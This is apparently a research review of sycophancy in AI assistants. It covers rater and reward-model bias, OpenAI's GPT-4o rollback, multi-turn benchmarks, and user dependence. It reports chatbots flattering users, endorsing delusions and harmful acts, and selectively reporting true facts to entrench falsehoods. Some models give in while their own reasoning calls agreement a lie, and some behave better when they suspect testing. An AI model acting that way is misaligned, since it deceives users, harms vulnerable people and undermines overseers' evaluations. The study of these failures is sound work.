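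Comfort is a difficult case when it conflicts with the truth. Suppose a grieving woman asks whether her father would have lived if she had called the doctor a day earlier, and the honest answer is "possibly". She can't change what happened, so a soothing reply that emphasizes how much she can't know may serve her better than an estimate of the odds. But if her mother now has the same symptoms, that reply could be dangerous, because she needs to know that a day can matter.

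Tests that count every agreement as sycophancy will therefore overstate it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label the user's claim, with labels such as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and then to place the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts against the assistant only where the claim called for correction. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 percent of 299 examples. Such a grader can handle the business plan, but the grieving daughter's case depends on her mother's health, which she may not have mentioned.

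### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of human ratings collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and the researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful replies.

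The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Sycophantic replies usually scored below corrections that explained the error, but still scored higher 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each sycophantic reply was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these replies were probably much more persuasive than ordinary flattery. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so ignorance explains their mistakes better than present bias does.

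Optimizing against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the assistant's feedback on a text came to depend more on whether the user liked the text, and the assistant repeated more of users' mistakes. But when the preference model was used to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies agreed with wrong answers and repeated mistakes less often. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

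Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked whether raters favor agreement even when the user is wrong. They graded replies from three public datasets of human preferences and compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
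|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. In Anthropic's data, for example, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't generally prefer flattery. They also warn that if raters often prefer agreement because the user is right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, even where the user is wrong.

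Even if flattery wins most comparisons, training need not make it more common, because the Bradley–Terry formula also reflects how decisively each reply wins. Suppose a flattering reply competes with ten corrections that the assistant is equally likely to write. It beats each of nine clumsy corrections 60 percent of the time, but beats the tenth, which is excellent, only 1 percent of the time. Flattery wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the reward model scores it 0.41 points above each clumsy correction and 4.60 below the excellent one, so the corrections score about 0.09 points higher on average. Light training would then make flattery slightly rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove the general result, which depends on the average of these score differences, not the number of wins.

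They also suggest that the bias toward agreement should be strongest when people rate replies to their own messages, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to like a reply that confirms it. Chatbot Arena users, who rate replies to their own messages, showed the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture, but the three collections also differ in topics, instructions and models.

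Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading rules for a language model that emphasized or suppressed values likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on each version. Emphasizing these values produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them, while randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Personalization had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore become more sycophantic without further training.

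### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, combined several of these pressures. The update included separate changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

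Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behavior looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable user data and released the new version.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

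*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail on the decision. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates, which cover a slightly longer period than a thumbs-up, had become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, but the company gave more weight to the performance figures.

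It is hard to say how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

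The public reaction is some evidence against the idea that users want flattery. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated HH and complained right away that it called them geniuses and praised bad ideas. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Users exposed the company's mistake within days, and their complaints were short-term judgments, like the raters' judgments the company had relied on.

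The people who complained may have differed from those in the A/B test, and it is unclear whether anyone who liked HH at first changed their mind. A person may enjoy receiving a compliment, but seeing the same compliment given to a silly idea shows that it means little. Social media posts made that comparison easy. Users can therefore help correct sycophancy when it is obvious.

Milder sycophancy lasted longer. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was one of the updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, but some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version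 wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by year's end. User feedback, which had helped remove obvious flattery, was now pushing the company to make the assistant warmer again.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues examined advice that few users would recognize as flattery. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and measured how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

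The figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. In a third set, they endorsed 47 percent of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

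Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how such replies affect readers. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict that the forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much the endorsing version changed answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

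| Participants | Sure of being right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likely to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 804 imagined a conflict; the reply was warm or neutral | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| 801 imagined a conflict; the label said human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| 800 discussed a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing version more. If a developer had used their ratings as training labels, training would have rewarded the replies that made people less willing to apologize. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person, and 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement.

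A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports distinguishing warmth from sycophancy, and suggests that making an assistant sound colder would not solve the problem. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and coauthors in which training models to be warm made some of them less accurate and more sycophantic.

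Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence. Endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain their effect.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism but not with a neutral reply, partly because people often read neutral replies as taking their side. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than endorsement making them more certain. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have deserved the support. The researchers measured what people intended to do right after reading or chatting, and did not follow up to see whether they made peace or how they later rated the advice. Testing whether one-sided advice does lasting harm requires studies that run for weeks.

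The high ratings don't show that participants were present-biased either. If the chatbot has convinced someone that a friend was at fault, that person sees no later harm to weigh.

### From users' approval to the reward model

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study, also led the 2026 analysis of Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, while outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion, the assistant did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Most of these conversations escalated, but when users asked for moral verdicts, the pattern usually stayed stable throughout the conversation.

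These problems were concentrated in personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations on software development. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in about one in 2,100 conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in about one in 5,600. Both rates are probably underestimates, because many users never report back.

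Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. That helps explain why their thumbs ratings were above average, while ratings from users who regretted their actions were below average.

Users also gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations in general, but the best-of-32 test showed no similar bias in the preference model. The test's prompts were demanding, since Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering answer, for example by asking for a verdict on a partner, and kept the 360 most likely to draw one out. Even so, choosing the highest-scoring reply neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it much. For comparison, the team simulated one selector that always avoided such replies and another that always chose them.

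This result limits the third premise, that training amplifies the bias in people's judgments. But training with a reward model that neither favors nor penalizes disempowering replies won't remove them either, so any tendency toward them that the assistant acquired earlier in training remains.

The team tested only one preference model, and the prompts do not resemble ordinary use. The language model that graded the replies was also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found that it classified some replies differently for no apparent reason, and graded others differently even though they gave identical advice, because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". In the thumbs data, potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team could not tell whether this was due to changes in the models, the users or users' choices about giving feedback.

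### How agreeable replies add up

The escalation that Sharma and colleagues observed does not require a gullible user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user is unsure whether they are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user states one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points toward danger with probability 2/5 if vaccines are safe and 3/5 if they are dangerous.

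Let $p$ be the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous. After a reply that points toward danger, the new belief $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{3/5}{2/5}\times\frac{p}{1-p}=1.5\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A user who starts at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1. One such reply raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, and a second raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. The user will therefore voice the false belief more often in later rounds, which gives a sycophantic chatbot more chances to confirm it. Once the replies pointing toward danger outnumber those pointing toward safety by 12, the user is over 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

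The chance that the next reply points toward danger depends on how the chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random, so the chance is always 40 percent. A sycophantic chatbot that can invent evidence confirms whatever the user has just said. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot must choose between the two real pieces. If the user has voiced the false belief, it reports danger when at least one piece points that way, which has probability $1-0.6^2=0.64$. If the user has voiced the true belief, it reports danger only when both pieces do, which has probability $0.4^2=0.16$. The table shows the results for chatbots that are always sycophantic.

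| Replies pointing toward danger so far | Belief in the falsehood | Next reply, impartial | Next reply, truthful but selective | Next reply, free to invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 49% | 69% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 60% | 92% |

An impartial chatbot's replies tend to bring the user back toward the truth, however mistaken the user has become. The selective chatbot's replies do so only until the user is about 71 percent sure of the falsehood. After that, most of its replies strengthen the false belief, even though all are true. A rater checking any single reply would find an accurate and relevant fact, and would see the problem only by noticing which facts the chatbot had left out over many rounds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also models sycophancy as a sampling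 problem.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99 percent sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence. Even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but not to the impartial level.

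Warning users also helped only partly. In another version, users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. They were much less likely to end up convinced of the falsehood. But when the chatbot invented evidence and 10 to 50 percent of its replies were sycophantic, they were still convinced more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, they noticed the pattern and discounted what they read. Selective truth was more dangerous to them than invented evidence, probably because it was harder to detect.

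The user in this model has no present bias and makes no errors of reasoning, so the harm can build up even if everyone weighs the future correctly. But the user has no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult, and the chatbot always has new evidence to offer. Real people may be better protected because they have other sources, or less protected because they reason less carefully. The model's probabilities are arbitrary, so the simulated rates are not estimates of how often this happens.

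Real chat logs contain a similar feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzes conversations in which users developed delusions, often that the chatbot was sentient. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 percent of their messages, and the chatbots in 28.6 percent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. This does not prove that the chatbots made the delusions grow, since something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could also have affected what users wrote.

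## What tests over many turns show

In a multi-turn evaluation, which scores an assistant over one or more whole conversations, researchers control what the user writes. They can put the same pressure on several models and see which ones give in, and when. Chat logs lack this control, so they can't show whether a chatbot made a user's delusion worse or only went along with it.

Some failures exist only across turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant first answers that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent, and later calls the delay deliberate. This change is sycophantic if the team lead only insisted that the assistant take their side, but right if the team lead produced a verified message in which the colleague admitted holding the work back. The final reply could be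 identical in both cases. A test with one message and one reply would miss the problem, since the assistant has no earlier position to abandon. A per-response rater who reads the whole conversation before judging the last reply could catch it.

### Scripts, simulated users and replays

The simplest way to build a test conversation is to write the user's side in advance. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) does this for SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 conversations with five user messages each. In the debate part, the assistant gets a position to defend, and the user then sends the same message four times, disagreeing and asking for another short response. The message gives the assistant no new reason to change its position. In the other parts, the user defends a stereotype or a false belief with personal anecdotes, claims that others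 agree, and similar tactics. Every model gets the same user messages, but they can't be adapted to its replies.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to simulate a user who is confident and wrong. At each turn, the simulated user reads the assistant's last reply, picks one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to what everybody knows, and writes a one-sentence challenge. It must make a new argument every time and is not allowed to concede. The conversation ends when the assistant gives in or after 25 turns. The simulated users in FIGS are less relentless. Each has a personal situation, a texting style and a plan for five messages, which it adapts to the assistant's replies.

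Researchers can also replay real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. The model being tested receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. For the following test item, the researchers restore the original chatbot's reply and continue with what the person actually wrote next. The user's messages are therefore real, but none of them respond to the model being tested. If that model would have calmed the person down at the third message, the later messages would not reflect it.

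A language model usually does the scoring. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o record when an assistant first abandoned its position and, in the debates, how often it switched. Tang and colleagues' judge rates the firmness of each reply from 0 to 4, and counts a collapse only when the assistant states the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. This strict rule misses some bad replies. In one conversation about a stereotype, the assistant told a traveler that they didn't have to believe everyone in a country was out to get them, but should act as if it were true. The judge gave this reply a 1, the score for replies that mostly validate the user, and flagged the discriminatory advice separately, but did not count the reply as a collapse. FIGS scores each conversation from 1 to 4, based on its worst turn.

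### Small risks add up

Suppose an assistant has a 5 percent chance of yielding at each turn, whatever happened before. The chance that it has yielded at least once in $n$ turns is

$$1-0.95^{\,n}.$$

| Turns | Chance of having yielded at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 72% |

A single-turn test would correctly score this assistant at 95 percent for one reply, but the assistant would give way to four in ten users who argued for ten turns.

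The assistant in this example is as likely to yield at turn 25 as at turn 1, so a total that rises with conversation length does not prove that a model becomes more likely to yield as a conversation goes on. Testing for that requires measuring the risk per turn among conversations where the model has not yet yielded. The formula also assumes that turns are independent. If the assistant always yielded on 5 percent of topics and never on the rest, the total would be 5 percent after ten turns, the same as after one. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

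### Users who keep disagreeing

Early multi-turn tests of sycophancy, such as the FlipFlop experiment, challenged a model's answer only once. Tests with longer dialogues followed in 2025. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) measured four kinds of sycophantic bias and checked whether remedies still worked after the first exchange. In SYCON-Bench, GPT-4o kept its assigned debating position for an average of 4.67 turns out of five, but lasted only 1.23 turns against a user defending a stereotype and 2.92 against one with a false belief.

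SPINE, from September 2026, uses newer models and many more turns. Tang and colleagues tested four commercial models on 100 questions that contain a false assumption, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight. The first two columns of figures below are their results. The other three are average risks per challenge, calculated from their published rates after excluding the 2 to 8 questions per model on which the model missed the false assumption from the start.

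| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Risk per challenge, turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 12% | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 15% | 32% | 0% |

As Tang and colleagues stress, a five-turn test would have missed many of these collapses. But only Gemini became clearly easier to move after the fifth turn. For the other three models, the totals grew mainly because the user kept trying. The low risks at the end are harder to interpret. By turn 20, GPT-5.6 Terra was still holding on 42 questions and Gemini on three, presumably the ones where each had been firmest from the start. A model could be weakening on every question while the average risk fell, because the questions on which it gives way most easily drop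 out first.

All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. By turn 25, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the stereotype in 20 percent of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 21 percent, DeepSeek in 55 percent and Gemini in 62 percent.

FIGS comes closer to everyday use than a test in which the user argues for 25 turns without conceding a point, and it includes more recent models. For FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models on 390 scenarios designed to invite sycophancy, in areas such as work, family and health. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4 percent of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4 percent, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. About a third of the failures were severe, meaning the sycophantic claim was central to the reply or changed its recommendation. The most common fault was giving in to pressure without new evidence. No model was marked down for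 refusing to update when the user supplied good evidence.

These rates describe hard cases. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, and when only one made another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fail, they kept that one. They report that 94 percent of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would have put 80 percent of failures there. The plans also leave some of the user's pressure for later messages, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

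FIGS also scores whether replies acknowledge what users say about their feelings, using 110 further scenarios. With an instruction to put accuracy first, Gemini's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, but its failures to respond properly to the person rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, while failures to respond properly to the person rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. A longer instruction asking for both firmness and warmth cut sycophancy to 24.9 percent for Gemini and 8.2 percent for Astra, without making either model's replies colder. The team tuned that instruction by hand using its own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

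### Delusions, crises and emotional reliance

An assistant does little damage when it gives in to a user about how stoplights work, but researchers have also built tests for conversations in which a user may be losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, an early multi-turn test with 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each. Language models score whether the assistant confirms a delusion, helps with something harmful or steps in to protect the user. *AI Psychosis* (2026) instead rates how delusional each message from a simulated user is. In a sample dialogue, the user describes an imagined guide named Mira, and the chatbot answers that she feels "like someone who's been real all along". Scoring the user's messages comes closer to measuring the chatbot's influence, although the user here is also a language model.

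DelusionEval has the most realistic material. Moore and colleagues scored replies for 16 behaviors, grouped into broader categories. One category is delusional content, such as endorsing a user's delusion. GPT-5.4's replies contained delusional content 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86.2 percent for the chatbots in the original transcripts. The last figure is a misleading baseline because the team picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same passages, its rate was 50.3 percent. A newer model that scores 50 percent has therefore not improved on GPT-4o.

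Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusional content, but GPT-5.4 did much better than all three. When users talked about suicide or violence, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2 percent of its replies, compared with 25.0 percent of replies in the original transcripts.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that in its own pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages about self-harm that involved clear risk. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, assessed chatbots as mental health support for teenagers and warned that strong performance on single messages was masking failures over many turns.

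Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports both kinds of test. In the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes the user's messages. A conversation passes only if the assistant behaves appropriately throughout. The table shows the results without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and with the one Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

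| Topic | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (±6) | 100% |

The length of the conversations may explain only part of the gap between 99.3 and 60 percent. If each reply were independently safe 99.3 percent of the time, 93 percent of ten-reply conversations would pass. For only 60 percent to pass, each reply would have to be safe about 95 percent of the time. The conversations therefore seem to be harder in some other way. They have different prompts and a different scoring guide, and a simulated user tries to draw the assistant in. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the company lists this as something to improve. Some of the poor replies discouraged self-harm and directed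 the user to human help, but also acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief. A scorer who looked only for dangerous instructions would have passed those replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can typically be recognized only from the conversation as a whole. Astra did significantly better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests the model with a safeguard that collects warning signs across separate conversations.

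In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test set for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, with language models as graders. The 2026 card reports an improvement on a version for users under 18. Both test whether a reply breaks the company's rules on encouraging dependence, which is easier to check than whether a user has become dependent. The company builds such tests from difficult examples, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. OpenAI has also announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

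### What causes the decline

Assistants do worse over many turns in most of these tests, as critics of per-response judgments would expect. But a long conversation can go badly for reasons unrelated to how raters judged single replies.

Models handle information poorly when it is scattered over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and coauthors split tasks from ordinary single-turn tests, including school mathematics problems, into pieces. The simulated user's first message gives the overall question, and each later message adds one fact or condition. The user has no false belief and puts no pressure on the model, and the correct answer is the same as when the whole task arrives at once. Models still do worse, so quality can drop over several turns without any sycophancy.

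Conversation length also mattered in DelusionEval. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before a passage, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The earlier messages often contained bad replies by the original chatbot, which the tested model might have imitated, so the team estimated the effect of length separately from that of those replies. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and reduced discouragement of harm by about 4, with no detectable effect on sycophancy. But a longer history also contains more of what the user believes and feels, so the estimate doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the user's influence.

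SPINE better isolates the user's influence. In it, Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same 100 questions with the fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench and with their own simulated user. By turn 5, the model had collapsed on 20 percent of questions with the scripts and 50 percent with the simulated user. Both tests had the same number of turns, so the difference must come largely from what the user said. Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for appeals to logic and 22 percent for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so it may have appealed to emotion when the assistant was already wavering.

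Models often gave in even though their reasoning still contained the correct answer. Tang and colleagues had another model search the reasoning that some models write before they reply, looking for the correct answer at the moment of collapse. On the factual questions, the answer was there in 83 percent of the collapses they examined for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply at turn 12 agreed and left the correction out. A learned tendency to please could explain a case like that, but forgetting can't.

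More turns do not always increase sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Spreading the pressure over several turns made the models' reasoning more sycophantic on only one set of questions and less sycophantic on the others.

It is harder to establish whether training on single replies is to blame. Hong and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and concluded that this training amplifies sycophancy, but their results were mixed. Five of the six assistants gave in to stereotypes sooner than their base versions (the models before this training), while four of the six held out longer on false beliefs. Base models are also hard to test. Tang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B Base frequently repeated a fixed reply, which their judge scored as holding firm even though it didn't respond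 to what the user said. And assistant training changes so much at once that a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of judging replies one at a time.

The results of SYCON-Bench, SPINE, FIGS and DelusionEval show how assistants behave over many turns, but not how much of that behavior would change if training rewarded longer stretches of conversation. The right experiment would be to train two copies of one model on the same conversations, rewarding one for each reply and the other for the whole interaction, and then test both with something like SPINE. None of the four includes this comparison.

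Some of the evidence suggests that what raters reward matters as well as how far ahead they look. Tang and colleagues think models resist stereotypes better because safety training penalizes endorsing them, while nothing comparable teaches a model to stand by a fact when a user keeps objecting. If they are right, a developer could make progress with per-response training by including long arguments in the training messages and having raters give lower scores to replies that give in. The results in FIGS also suggest this. A few paragraphs of instructions sharply reduced sycophancy over five replies, so the models could already hold a position but often didn't by default.

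### How far to trust the tests

Scoring errors add up over turns, just as the assistant's failures do. SPINE ends a conversation at the first reply that the judge labels a collapse. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound replies would record a false collapse in 22 percent of 25-turn conversations, since $1-0.99^{25}\approx 0.22$. The strict definition of collapse is meant to prevent this. Tang and colleagues had one person label 100 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and that person's labels matched the judge's on 88 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the models under test, so its own score calls for extra caution.

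The FIGS judge's sycophancy ratings matched human ratings about as well as human raters matched one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.63 on held-out conversations, and the human raters scored 0.60. Its agreement with people is therefore limited partly by their own disagreement about what counts as sycophancy. The scoring method in DelusionEval matched human labels 78 percent of the time and scored 0.57 on a similar scale. That is accurate enough to distinguish 15.6 percent from 64.1 percent, but a gap of a few points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

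Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better as a result. OpenAI lists this as a limit of its alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra and cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Anthropic runs about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which another model looks for bad behavior, and tracks how often the tested model speculates that it is being evaluated. Claude Fable 5.1 did so about as often as earlier models. The company warns that flaws in a simulated setting can reveal the test, and that its coverage of very long conversations is limited. SPINE's instructions give the tested models no hint of the evaluation, but a string of one-sentence objections, each with a new argument, may reveal it. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognize as tests because real people wrote the user's messages.

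The simulated user is the least certain part of these tests, and changing it can change the results a great deal. When Tang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, as the simulated user, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn 25 fell from 92 to 75 percent. Pulipaka and colleagues tried three simulators and got stable rates of sycophancy, but stronger simulators exposed more replies that ignored the user's feelings. Stable results across simulators show that a test is repeatable, but not that the simulators act like people, who lose interest, change the subject, accept a good explanation or come back the next day with the same worry. Researchers could check this by giving human participants the same false beliefs and comparing how the conversations unfold. Rankings of models are probably safer to use than the rates themselves, as long as every model faced the same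 simulator.

Even a perfect simulation of one conversation wouldn't show how months of use affect someone. FIGS stops after five replies, and Pulipaka and colleagues say it doesn't cover relationships that span many sessions. The people in DelusionEval had such relationships with their chatbots, but there were only 18, and all had reported harm, so their transcripts can't show how often long use is harmful.

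## Dependence: what repeated use does to users

Simulated conversations can't show how weeks of use affect people, so several research teams have recruited people to talk to a chatbot regularly and measured what changed. These trials bear on the critics' fourth premise, that harm accumulates and nothing corrects it. Over three or four weeks, people grew somewhat more attached to warm or flattering chatbots, but their well-being hardly changed. The clearest losses were in skill and appeared within an hour.

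### Five things people call dependence

Suppose a junior programmer uses an assistant every day. Any of the following could be true of her, with or without the others.

| Kind | What she does | When it counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Useful reliance | Has the assistant write routine code that she could write and check herself | Only if she is stuck when it fails |
| Habit | Opens it before thinking about a problem, because she did so yesterday | If she would rather work another way |
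| Emotional attachment | Misses it when she can't use it | If it crowds out people she cares about, or brings distress with little pleasure |
| Loss of skill | Can no longer find a bug without it | If she, or someone who relies on her, needs that skill |
| Compulsive use | Keeps chatting at two in the morning after deciding to stop at midnight | Nearly always, because she is breaking her own plan |

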